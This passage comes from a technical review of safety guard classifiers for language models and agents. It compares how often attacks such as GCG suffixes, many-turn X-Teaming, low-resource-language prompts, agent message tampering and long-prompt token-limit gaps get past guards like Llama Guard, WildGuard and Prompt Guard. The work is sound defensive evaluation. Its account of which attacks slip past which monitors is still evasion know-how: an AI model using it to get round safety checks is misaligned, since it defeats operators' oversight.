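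The tables with separate columns do support one finding of the pooled benchmark, that larger guards aren't reliably better. ShieldGemma, the largest guard in *DARWIN*'s table at 9 billion parameters, has the lowest average recall. The five existing guards with 8 billion parameters range from 69.5% to 89.0% average recall. Prompt Guard, at about a hundredth of that size, beats the 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard on human-written templates in both studies that tested them. The guards also differ in training data and policy, so these comparisons don't isolate size, but they give no reason to choose a guard by its parameter count.

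It also helps to check how each team ran a guard before comparing its scores across these benchmarks. *DARWIN* used Granite Guardian's built-in harm criterion, whereas Artificial Analysis wrote a longer one that names jailbreak attempts and exempts educational and fictional content. Both rows are labelled Granite Guardian 4.1 8B, but the guard applied a different criterion in each.

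## Why a guard that stops one kind of attack misses another

In Wang and colleagues' results, WildGuard misses at most 6% of the prompts from five attacks and at least half of the prompts from the other four. A pattern like this can have at least five causes. The guard may measure something that only one attack family has, its developers may have trained it for a different task, or it may receive too little of the conversation. The test prompts may also resemble the guard's training data, or they may not be the kind of input that the guard is meant to flag. Several of these causes can affect the same cell.

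### Measuring a side effect of one attack

A perplexity filter is the simplest case. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to xₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if every token has a probability of 1/1,000, it is 1,000. GCG's unreadable suffixes consist of tokens that a language model doesn't expect, so they push the perplexity up. A jailbreak written in ordinary prose has no such tokens, however harmful the request.

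The perplexity filter in Wang and colleagues' study blocked some of the GCG prompts and nothing from the other eight attacks. The researchers set its threshold leniently, at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench. A stricter filter would have blocked more, but the JailbreakBench team's own filter, which was strict enough to stop nearly all GCG attacks on Vicuna, still had no effect on PAIR or on the human-written template. Lowering the threshold further would mainly flag oddly worded text, whether or not it was harmful.

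It is more surprising that Wang and colleagues' filter passed the Bengali prompts, because the filter uses Llama 2, and Bengali is hardly typical of the text that model learned from. The alphabet may be the reason. Llama 2 breaks many Bengali characters into several tokens, and once the first part of a character has appeared, the rest is easy to predict, so the prompt's tokens are easier to predict on average. Zulu uses the Latin alphabet, so its letters aren't split this way. That would fit with Chu and colleagues' filter having blocked most Zulu prompts, but theirs was a different filter, so this is only a guess.

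SmoothLLM relies on another side effect. An optimised suffix tends to stop working when SmoothLLM changes a few of its characters, while an ordinary request keeps its meaning. With SmoothLLM in front of Llama 3, GCG's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 13% to 2%. The next largest drop was 6 points, for X-Teaming, whose ASR varies by about that much between runs.

### Training for a different question

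Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to recognise harmful subjects and Prompt Guard to recognise attempts to manipulate a model. Neither task includes checking whether the user authorised an action, which also matters for an agent, a model that takes actions such as booking travel or moving money. An action can be unauthorised even if every word describing it is harmless.

In an example from *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which develops a guard for agents, a user asks an agent to find a cheap flight and a well-rated car-rental company. An attacker who can alter the agent's messages adds a request for a calendar entry about booking a hotel. No list of hazard categories would include a calendar entry. A generic guard in the case study recorded that the user's original request didn't mention a calendar, but approved the entry because the action seemed low-impact.

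Their benchmark, FORK-World, has 677 scenarios. In 474 of them the user is honest and a third party tampers with what the agent receives. In the other 203 the user is the attacker. The attacker can adapt to the guard's messages and gets five attempts at each scenario, and an attack succeeds if any attempt has its intended effect in the simulated environment. These are the ASRs for Llama Guard 3 8B and for TS-Guard, whose developers trained it to judge each tool call before the agent makes it:

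| Agent | Attacker | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | TS-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Third party | 66.3% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Third party | 73.9% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Third party | 95.0% | 92.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The user | 54.9% | 48.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | The user | 56.0% | 50.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | The user | 76.6% | 73.1% | 57.4% |

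When a third party attacked the Claude agent, adding Llama Guard 3 prevented about six successful attacks in 474 scenarios, which could easily be chance. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the agent, it prevented about 28. Every guard received a description of the agent and its system, along with the honest user's original request, so missing information doesn't explain this. Llama Guard 3 could in principle have compared the action with the request, but Meta hadn't trained it to do so.

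TS-Guard does better in all three third-party rows. When the user is the attacker, there is no honest request to compare an action with, and TS-Guard loses its lead with two of the agents. The differences for those two agents are 0.7 and 3.3 points, too small to rank the guards on 203 scenarios. Still, we would expect this contrast with the first two rows if TS-Guard's advantage came from recognising unauthorised actions.

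Perhaps Llama Guard 3 did badly only because an adaptive attacker with five attempts can beat almost any guard. AgentDojo, an older agent benchmark, allows a check, since Man and colleagues ran it with fixed attacks and a single attempt. On the Qwen agent, the ASR was 32.7% with no guard, 31.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 5.3% with TS-Guard. Llama Guard 3 was therefore nearly useless against these attacks even when nobody adapted to it. (The other two agents can't settle the matter, because at most 0.2% of the attacks succeeded on them without a guard.)

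Adaptation does seem to matter for TS-Guard, since the ASR against it on the same agent is 54.6% in FORK-World. But the FORK-World attacker also has more attempts and can rewrite the user's messages, so adaptation doesn't account for all of the difference. Part of TS-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 may also come from returning its analysis of a rejected call to the agent, which can then correct its plan.

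Chat guards have a similar problem with prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into the text an application processes. Wang and colleagues ran 203 injections through guards built on language models. The guards caught only a modest share, though the injections didn't make them write something other than a verdict. An injected instruction doesn't have to mention anything harmful, so a guard trained to detect harm may miss it.

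### Seeing only part of the exchange

Even a guard trained for the right task can miss an attack if the text it checks doesn't show the harm. The harm may be apparent only from the whole conversation, or only once the target model has put the fragments of a request together in its reply.

Wang and colleagues tested GuardReasoner and WildGuard both on the prompt and on the reply, and they count the output versions among the guards that take the dialogue history into account. The ASRs on Llama 3 show how much the position matters:

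| Attack | No guard | GuardReasoner, input | GuardReasoner, output | WildGuard, input | WildGuard, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 7.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 9% |
| DrAttack | 10% | 8% | 3% | 8% | 6% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| ActorAttack | 22.7% | 14.3% | 10.7% | 15.0% | 14.8% |
| X-Teaming | 91% | 92% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

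Whether a guard does better checking the prompt or the reply depends on the attack. Both input versions do better in the top two rows, and both output versions do better in the next three. This is probably because a human-written template, or a variation on one, is conspicuous in the prompt but doesn't appear in the reply. DrAttack hides the request in the prompt, but the reply has to contain the harmful help for the attack to succeed.

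Some of these gaps are tiny. The Bengali gaps are two or three prompts, and WildGuard's two versions differ by about one ActorAttack conversation in 600. GuardReasoner's improvement on ActorAttack is larger, at about 22 conversations.

Guards that receive the dialogue history still miss some many-turn attacks, so a narrow view doesn't seem to be the whole problem. GuardReasoner's output version cuts ActorAttack's ASR by about half compared with no guard, but X-Teaming succeeds at least 95% of the time against both output guards. X-Teaming may succeed because, unlike ActorAttack, it adapts as it goes. Or the guards' developers may have trained them on few long conversations, so a guard could receive the whole exchange and still not recognise the pattern.

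The comparison in the table can't separate these explanations, partly because moving a guard from the input to the output gives it both the reply and more of the conversation. A more informative test would give the same guard the last message alone, then the whole conversation, and then the conversation with the reply. If adding the earlier messages removes most of the misses, the guard needed those messages. If neither addition helps, giving the guard more context won't fix the problem.

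Input length can cause a similar problem within a single prompt. Small encoders often read at most 512 tokens at a time, while the target model can read far more. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that exploited this gap to get past the larger Prompt Guard 2 every time. Reading a long prompt in pieces may not be enough, because each piece can contain too little of the malicious instruction to raise its score.

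### Test prompts that resemble the training data

A guard may also do well in one column because it was trained on that column's prompts or very similar ones. It would then do worse on new prompts even if they were no harder.

The most direct evidence on this comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), which tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was correct on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error for the new set is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Young suggests that the guard may have been trained on public benchmarks or overfitted to them.

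These percentages are accuracies, and the two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 labelled harmful and 10 labelled harmless. A guard that labelled everything safe would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points without any contamination.

We can calculate recall on the harmful prompts alone from Young's reported totals, but only as a range, because the paper doesn't report how each guard did on the ten harmless new prompts.

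| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's fall is just as large on this measure, but Llama Guard 3's apparent fall of 26 points nearly disappears, because it came from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. This describes it better than Young's recommendation of it as one of the guards that generalise best, which is based on its accuracy falling by only 6.5 points.

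The three guards with high recall on public prompts all had much lower recall on the new ones. This could be due to contamination, or simply because the new prompts are harder. Most of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful or use well-known jailbreak templates, while more than half of the new ones present the request as academic research or company business. The ten guards together made errors on 96.8% of the business prompts, about 55% to 57% of the public jailbreaks, and 9% to 28% of the JailbreakBench requests, depending on the category. Young wrote the new prompts in styles he expected to work, and he acknowledges that the gap could have causes other than memorisation.

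Llama Guard 3's results don't necessarily count against this simpler account, even though Meta probably didn't train it on jailbreaks and it did about equally badly on both sets. It caught only about a fifth of the public prompts, and it could be missing the two sets for different reasons. Many public jailbreaks mention no specific harm for it to recognise, while the new prompts make a harmful subject sound respectable.

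The labels are also a problem. One example in the new set asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another is a bereaved customer's appeal for a late refund. The study's totals imply that the model should refuse both. Most operators would want the first question answered, and refunds aren't among Llama Guard's fourteen hazard categories. Even perfect agreement between two annotators on such labels wouldn't show that they were applying the same policy as the guard.

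Qwen3Guard flagged at most 49 of the 135 prompts labelled harmful. For its recall to be 90%, about 80 of those labels would have to be wrong, and the guard would have to have caught nearly all of the remaining 54 or so prompts. That seems like too many wrong labels, but the published examples are ambiguous enough that the possibility can't be dismissed. Labelling errors probably explain some of the 57-point fall and harder prompts some more, but the study doesn't show whether contamination also contributed.

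One could test for contamination by writing new prompts in the same style as the public ones, with similar requests and equally obvious harm. A guard that had memorised the public prompts would have lower recall on the new ones. If its recall were the same on both, the 33.8% would more likely be due to the new styles or the labels.

A guard can also do badly on unfamiliar prompts without any leak of test data. Neves and colleagues found that the first version of their detector, GuardNet, did well on data like its training set but had an F1 of only 0.46 on a separate dataset. F1 rose to 0.87 when they trained the same architecture on a wider range of data, because the first training set had too few examples of attacks like those in the separate dataset.

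### Benchmarks that change the task

Neves and colleagues also report a larger drop for protectai-v2, a prompt injection detector with 184 million parameters. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for their project, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. They interpret this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and couldn't generalise to ones published after its release.

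But JBB-Behaviors contains no attacks in this sense. It consists of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and their 100 harmless counterparts, all asked plainly. Young uses it as an example of direct requests with explicit harm and no framing around them. None of these requests contains injected instructions, so a detector of such instructions can label them all clean and still be correct at its own task. protectai-v2 did nearly that, flagging none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

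In *DARWIN*, protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly all of them, but this doesn't show that Llama Guard 3 is the better injection detector. It does show that protectai-v2 is the wrong tool for blocking plainly harmful requests, but not that it fails to detect new injections.

The way the study calculates F1 makes the collapse look even worse. In terms of counts,

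F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of harmful prompts flagged, FP the number of harmless prompts flagged and FN the number of harmful prompts missed. If TP is zero, so is F1. Neves and colleagues say that they report the best F1 over a range of thresholds. But a threshold low enough to flag everything would give 100 true positives, 100 false positives and no misses, for an F1 of 200 ÷ 300 = 0.667. The best F1 over all thresholds therefore can't be lower than 0.667 on this dataset, and the range they tried must have stopped too soon.

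AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. For protectai-v2 it was 0.600, which is poor but better than chance. GuardNet's AUROC was 0.747. Its best F1 was 0.714, only slightly above the F1 for flagging everything, and at the threshold that produced it, GuardNet flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

Results from four general-purpose chat models on the same test suggest that the definition of the task matters a good deal. The researchers asked each model how likely a prompt was to be an injection and how likely it was to be a jailbreak, then used the higher number.

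| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 19% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28% | 3% |

Llama 3.1 appears to classify a plain harmful request as a jailbreak, while Qwen2.5 mostly doesn't. Qwen2.5's answers are defensible, since a plain request contains no attempt to get around refusal training, but Qwen2.5 scores much lower on the benchmark.

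None of this rules out contamination in protectai-v2. Its perfect score came from a test that Neves and colleagues describe as partly leaked, because the language model that wrote the prompts may have reproduced publicly known attacks. Fifty prompts is also too few to establish much. If the detector scored much lower on the same task with injections written after its release, that would be much better evidence of memorisation.

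### The same requests with and without each disguise

Most of these explanations make different predictions about a simple experiment. Start with a list of harmful requests and a harmless counterpart for each. Run all of them through the guard as they are, then run them again under each disguise, after a judge has checked that the disguised versions still ask for the same things. These invented flag rates show three possible results:

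| Guard | Harmful, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, plain | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| B | 2% | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| C | 95% | 90% | 3% | 5% |

Guard A detects harmful requests only when the harm is stated openly. Guard B detects the disguise, almost regardless of whether the request is harmful, as a perplexity filter would with adversarial suffixes. Guard C detects harmful requests even when they are disguised. An ordinary attack table has only the second column, where B looks slightly better than C. On a benchmark of plain requests, B would appear to fail completely.

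Studies leave out the harmless disguised prompts more often than any other part. Whether B's 93% on these prompts is a fault depends on the disguise. Harmless users hardly ever add unreadable suffixes to their questions, so an operator may be happy to block every prompt that has one. But many harmless users write in Bengali or hold long conversations, and a guard that blocks those disguises would block them too.

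Further tests can help explain Guard A's misses. The researcher can rerun the guard on the full conversation and the reply. If the misses disappear, the guard's original input left out text it needed. If they remain, its training may not have covered that disguise. To check whether the guard memorised the benchmark, the researcher can repeat the experiment with newly written requests of the same kind. A guard that had memorised the old requests would flag fewer of the new ones even without a disguise.

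Some published results come close to this design. Six of the nine attacks in Wang and colleagues' table start from the same 100 requests, but the table has no column for the undisguised versions. Tehabsim and colleagues came closer with a control that removed only the suffix from the SAA prompts. On Llama 2, but not on Vicuna, they traced most of MTK's misses to the suffix.

*DARWIN* has both plain and disguised versions of HarmBench's requests. Qwen3Guard missed only 1.8% of the plain ones, so policy differences can't explain much of its trouble with the disguised ones. The attacks' extra tries explain part of it. HarmBench has been public since 2024, and if its requests were in Qwen3Guard's training data, 1.8% is too low a baseline for requests the guard hasn't seen.

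## Fine-tuned classifiers tested on attacks left out of their training

Familiar prompts could inflate a guard's score, and one way to prevent this is to keep a whole attack family out of training and use it only for testing. Researchers who fine-tune their own classifiers can do this because they choose the training data. Outsiders usually can't tell which attacks developers used to train a ready-made guard.

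These experiments produce a second kind of table, in which each row is a training set instead of a guard. The researcher trains one classifier per attack family, all with the same architecture, and tests each one on every family. M(i, j) is the score of the classifier trained on family i and tested on family j.

The diagonal cell M(j, j) is the score on new prompts from the classifier's own training family. Some families are harder to detect than others, so this cell is the standard for the rest of column j:

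transfer loss from i to j = M(j, j) − M(i, j).

A small loss in an off-diagonal cell means that what the classifier learned from family i also works on family j. M(A, B) and M(B, A) often differ. Suppose A's prompts carry an odd suffix, and B's carry the same kind of suffix plus a fictional story. A classifier trained on A learns to detect the suffix and so catches B, but one trained on B may rely on the story and miss A.

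In a leave-one-family-out test, the researcher instead trains the classifier on every family but one, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for each family, which gives one cell per family. This is closer to what an operator faces after training on all known attacks and then meeting a new one. The full table shows where training on one family helps a classifier detect another. In both designs, the test family is missing only from the fine-tuning. If the researcher starts from an existing guard or language model, that model's earlier training may have included the family.

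### Four datasets crossed with each other

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained on one dataset and tested on another, using four datasets for a total of 12 transfers. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts, some plain and some disguised. BeaverTailsQA contains question-answer pairs, with each label applying to the pair as a whole. TomGibbs contains jailbreaks that replace words using a cipher. Because the transfers are between datasets rather than attack families, the harmless examples and the meaning of the labels change along with the attacks.

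For each dataset, Qiu and Li fine-tuned a text encoder to place harmful examples close together and away from harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression to the encoder's output. The cells give AUROC, and the last row is for Llama Guard 3 without fine-tuning on these datasets.

| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTailsQA | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.741 | 0.841 |
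| WildJailbreak | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.769 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 0.803 | 0.762 | 0.894 | 0.689 |
| TomGibbs | 0.690 | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.958 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.678 | 0.728 | 0.704 | 0.654 |

The only off-diagonal cells above 0.85 are the two between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. These datasets share some prompts, so the classifier's development data included part of its test set. Without those two cells, mean transfer accuracy falls from 70.3% to 66.1%.

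The bottom row shows how much a fine-tuned classifier's lead can depend on the test dataset. On WildGuardMix, the classifier trained on that dataset beats Llama Guard 3 by 0.31. But Llama Guard 3 beats the fine-tuned classifier in three of the ten transfers where the training and test sets share no prompts. A paper that fine-tunes a classifier on one dataset and compares it with a ready-made guard on the same dataset is comparing a diagonal cell with something closer to an off-diagonal one.

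The most unequal pair is WildJailbreak and BeaverTailsQA. A classifier trained on WildJailbreak scores 0.595 on BeaverTailsQA, while one trained on BeaverTailsQA scores 0.762 on WildJailbreak, a gap of 0.167. Part of this gap exists because BeaverTailsQA is the harder test for every classifier, including the one trained on it. The transfer losses are 0.299 in the first direction and 0.229 in the second, a gap of 0.07. This remaining difference might come from the labels. A classifier trained on prompts has learned to flag alarming questions, and many BeaverTailsQA examples pair an alarming question with a safe answer.

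The losses for TomGibbs and WildGuardMix are still very unequal, at about 0.30 when the classifier is trained on TomGibbs and tested on WildGuardMix, and 0.12 the other way round. TomGibbs is the narrower dataset, but it also supplied only 2,880 training examples, compared with 36,000 for WildGuardMix, so the table can't separate the effect of less variety from the effect of less data.

### Why recall alone can make transfer look good

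Qiu and Li counted both kinds of error at the threshold they had chosen on the training dataset. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of harmful examples missed, and the second is the percentage of harmless examples flagged.

| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTailsQA | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 6 / 5 | 11 / 4 | 20 / 46 | 11 / 41 |
| WildJailbreak | 6 / 13 | 5 / 4 | 37 / 47 | 15 / 48 |
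| BeaverTailsQA | 28 / 23 | 44 / 18 | 19 / 17 | 5 / 83 |
| TomGibbs | 8 / 82 | 11 / 72 | 3 / 91 | 1 / 11 |

The classifier trained on TomGibbs misses only 3% of harmful examples in BeaverTailsQA, fewer than the classifier trained on BeaverTailsQA itself, but it also flags 91% of the harmless examples. Flagging 91% of all examples at random would miss 9% of the harmful ones, so the classifier is only slightly better than random flagging. A paper that reported only recall would make this look like excellent transfer.

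Qiu and Li propose replacing the logistic regression with prototypes. They cluster the harmful and harmless training examples and give a new input the label of its nearest cluster centre. Averaged over the 12 transfers, this raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which they interpret as greater robustness. The false positive rate fell from 47.3% to 32.6%, but the miss rate rose from 16.7% to 26.1%. Mean AUROC hardly changed, from 0.764 to 0.769. Most of the difference is therefore fewer false positives in exchange for more misses, which an operator could also get by moving the threshold.

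### An asymmetry that may be noise

The rows and columns of these tables can also represent chat models. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, trained output classifiers on the replies of one small chat model and tested them on the replies of another. They call these chat models "generators", but they don't mean attack generators. Their classifier is a logistic regression on word frequencies, with labels from simple rules for refusals and harmful content.

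Transfer was best within a model family. Training on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and testing on the 1.5-billion-parameter version gave an AUROC of 0.95, the highest in the table. Training on the same small Qwen model and testing on Google's Gemma gave 0.52, barely better than chance, and training on Gemma and testing on Qwen gave 0.60.

The classifier trained on the small Qwen model did worse on Gemma than the classifier trained on Gemma did on Qwen, even though Qwen gave harmful replies much more often. For this pair, the result is the opposite of what we would expect from Luo and Gowda's suggestion that less safe models produce more explicit harmful replies, which teach a classifier cues that transfer better.

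The gap between the two cells may be due to chance. Gemma seldom gave harmful replies, so a test on Gemma has few positive examples. With ten harmful replies among 200, for instance, an AUROC near 0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is larger than the gap. Readers could check this if the table gave the number of harmful and harmless replies for each cell.

### Holding out one attack at a time

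An earlier study, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024), used the leave-one-out design on jailbreaks themselves. It collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 attack methods and trained probes on the activations of five open chat models. Each probe predicted from the activations at the prompt's last token whether the jailbreak would succeed. HarmBench's classifier supplied the labels, and half of the examples were successes.

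When the training and test sets both included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and held out each in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70%. Many probes did worse than guessing, and few exceeded 80%. The exception was a Mistral model with little safety training, on which the probes transferred better.

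A probe that is right 35% of the time, well below chance, has still learned a pattern, because reversing its answers would make it right 65% of the time. The pattern goes with success in the nine training attacks and with failure in the tenth. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, so there is no single signal of success for a probe to find.

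Differences in success rate between methods could explain part of the drop. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe could do well in the first test by identifying which method produced a prompt and predicting from that method's usual success rate. That would not help with a method left out of its training.

The study is also only indirect evidence about guards, because its probes had to tell successful jailbreak attempts from failed ones, while a guard should flag an attempt whether or not the target model would have resisted it. The probes' task may be harder, and which attempts count as successful changes from one target model to another.

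### A table in which every cell is perfect

Two studies from 2026 report almost no drop in performance on held-out attacks. One is about prompt injection and the other is about attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions, so neither covers jailbreaks in the sense of harmful requests.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, detect injections from the target model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next step. The model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. For every head, they calculate

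ρ = S_ins ÷ (S_ins + S_data),

where S_ins is the attention that the prompt's last token gives to the developer's instructions and S_data is the attention it gives to the data being processed. An injected instruction in the data pulls some heads' attention towards it, which lowers ρ for those heads. A linear probe combines the ratios into a prediction of whether the data contain an injection.

Using the chat model Qwen3-8B, the team trained a separate probe on each of six injection types and tested each probe on all six. They repeated this in four settings with different tasks and instructions. The AUROC was 1.000 in all 144 cases, so each probe scored as well on the five types left out of its training as on the one it was trained on.

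The six types are closely related, however. They differ mainly in how they introduce the injected instruction, for example by claiming authority or pretending that the original task is finished, and one type combines three of the others. All of them demand that the model reply only with a particular string, taken from a shared list of 98, and all end with the same instruction about the form of the reply. A probe trained on one type has therefore already been trained on some of the text in the other five.

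The harmless examples make the task easier still, because they are the same kinds of text without an injection, so the probe only has to detect whether a command was added. Other detectors also do well. Averaged over the tasks, protectai-v2 has an AUROC of 0.950 and a prompted language model 0.985, though Qin and colleagues trained neither on these injections. Attention Tracker, an earlier method that also uses attention, scores 1.000 on all six models in the study. Qin and colleagues describe detecting an injection as essentially trivial for their probe.

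They also trained a second probe to predict whether an injection would succeed, a question close to the one Kirch and colleagues asked. Its average AUROC over six models and four tasks was 0.953. Predicting success from the first probe's score gave only 0.707. The six-by-six table covers only detecting whether an injection is present, so it doesn't conflict with the failures in the 2024 study.

### Held-out families in prompt leakage

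The second study covers prompt leakage, in which a user tries to make an application reveal its system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector called AdvGuard that looks for patterns across a user's queries. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above a threshold, so repeated rewordings of one request form a growing group. A small neural network then classifies unusually large groups from the strength and arrangement of their links, without using the wording of the queries.

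Nayan and colleagues left each of four attack families out of training in turn, then tested the classifier on that family. Recall was 99.9% on one family and 100% on the other three, for a mean of 99.98%, with no false positives. Each test set had about 2,000 groups, half of them attacks, so the classifier missed roughly one attack group in 4,000 across the four tests.

AdvGuard's network receives similarity scores rather than the wording of queries. All four attack families produce many similar queries, so a held-out family may produce scores much like those in training, even though its wording may be quite different. This helps if attackers have to repeat themselves, but the test doesn't measure how well AdvGuard would detect an attack that succeeds in one query or varies its queries more.

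The harmless examples in the training and test sets came from a single pool, so the test had no unfamiliar harmless traffic either. The same paper includes other tests that mix the attacks with various kinds of harmless queries and don't hold out a family:

| Test | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attack families | 99.98% | 0% |
| Attacks mixed with five sets of single harmless queries | 91.1–100% | 0–3.4% |
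| Attacks mixed with OASST1 conversations | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks mixed with ChatAlpaca conversations | 99.0% | 1.2% |
| Attacks mixed with WildChat conversations | 98.0% | 3.4% |

The condition that was supposed to be hardest has the best result. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts groups of queries and the others count single queries. Even so, the harmless traffic appears to affect these results more than the novelty of the attack does. WildChat contains real conversations, where people often return to the same subject. The F1 of 85.7 on that test implies that about one alarm in four was false.

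Easy harmless examples and similarity between attack families can therefore explain much of both results, although neither study isolates them. A researcher could rerun the injection test without the shared closing instruction, then add harmless documents that contain instructions, such as recipes or emails with requests. For AdvGuard, a useful harmless set would consist of repeated rewordings of the same question by people dissatisfied with the answers. Scores that stayed near 100% under these conditions would be much better evidence of transfer.

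### Adding one example of a new attack

An operator who discovers a new attack can also retrain the guard on it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Rapid Response*, giving each defence only a few examples of each new jailbreak strategy. A language model then wrote many variations on each example, a step they call proliferation. Their most successful method was to fine-tune an input classifier to block the variations.

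Given one example of each strategy, this method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new jailbreaks from the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of those strategies. An attack that had succeeded on 48% of requests would then succeed on less than 0.2% in the first case and less than 3.2% in the second.

The first result resembles a diagonal cell, and the second lies between a diagonal and an off-diagonal cell, because the altered attacks still share much with the example. Both are large improvements, but the altered attacks retained up to 16 times as much of their original success as the attacks in the first result. Neither result measures how well the guard would do against an unrelated strategy it had no example of. The results also depended on which language model wrote the variations and how many it wrote.

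Adding a new attack family can also lower recall on the others, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues added SAA-style prompts to MTK's reference set. After each update, the operator should rerun the whole row, including the columns for harmless prompts.

### Learning the format instead of the request

Fine-tuning on jailbreaks can teach a classifier to recognise the disguise rather than the harmful request. Suppose half of the training prompts are harmful, and let h be the share of harmful prompts that have a disguise and b the share of harmless ones that do. Then

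P(harmful, given a disguise) = h ÷ (h + b).

If only harmful prompts have disguises, b is zero and this probability is 1. The classifier can then label every disguised training prompt correctly while ignoring the request. If disguises are equally common in both groups, the probability is one half, and the disguise alone gives no information about the label.

*DARWIN* therefore disguises harmless prompts to look harmful, as well as harmful prompts to look safe. For each training prompt, its attacker tries a series of disguises and keeps the first that makes the guard give the wrong label. The guard then trains on the plain and disguised versions with equal weight.

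Removing parts of this training (an ablation) shows how much the harmless prompts contribute. Each cell gives the share of harmless prompts that the guard allows. PIQA contains everyday physical reasoning questions, and JBB-Benign is the harmless half of JailbreakBench.

| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless prompts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
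| No harmless prompts at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Without the disguised harmless prompts, the false positive rate on PIQA rises from 1.2% to 18.5%. Without any harmless prompts, the guard flags 42% of questions about everyday objects and 75% of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign. Recall on harmful prompts also rises in both reduced versions, but *DARWIN* cautions that the guard may be blocking more of everything rather than recognising intent better. The same caution applies to its held-out attack families, where the attack success rate fell from 54% to 26% during training.

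These results fit the idea that the guard learns formats, but they don't prove it. Both harmless sets consist of plain prompts, which a guard that had learned only to flag disguises should still allow. The reduced training may instead have made the guard more likely to flag any prompt, because it had fewer harmless examples to balance the harmful ones. Testing each version on harmless prompts with and without a disguise absent from training would separate the two explanations.

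A classifier can also react too strongly to particular words. TomGibbs includes harmless conversations that use harmful or toxic words for innocent purposes. Qiu and Li replayed conversations turn by turn, gave their prototype detector the history so far, and counted a conversation as blocked if the detector flagged any turn. The detector flagged none of the 168 completely harmless conversations but 45% of the 160 harmless ones with alarming words. The logistic regression, with the threshold that had worked on complete prompts, flagged every conversation in the test.

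## Attackers that adapt to the guard

In the tests with held-out families, the attack was new to the classifier, but nobody had designed the prompts to get past that classifier. A real attacker whose prompt gets blocked can change it and try again. An adaptive attack automates this by using the guard's responses to decide what to try next.

### The order of play

An operator picks a guard and a threshold before the attacker chooses an attack. The attacker needs only one success, so the guard must block every try on every harmful request without blocking too many harmless users.

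The two invented guards, A and B, show how much this order can matter. Guard A lets through 5% of suffix attacks and 60% of many-turn conversations, while guard B lets through 45% and 10%. If the attacker had to commit to an attack first, the operator would answer suffixes with A and conversations with B. The attacker's best choice would be conversations, with a bypass rate of 10%. In practice the operator commits first and does best with B, whose worst cell is 45%. The guards and attacks haven't changed, so the rise from 10% to 45% comes entirely from who moves second. In any table of bypass rates,

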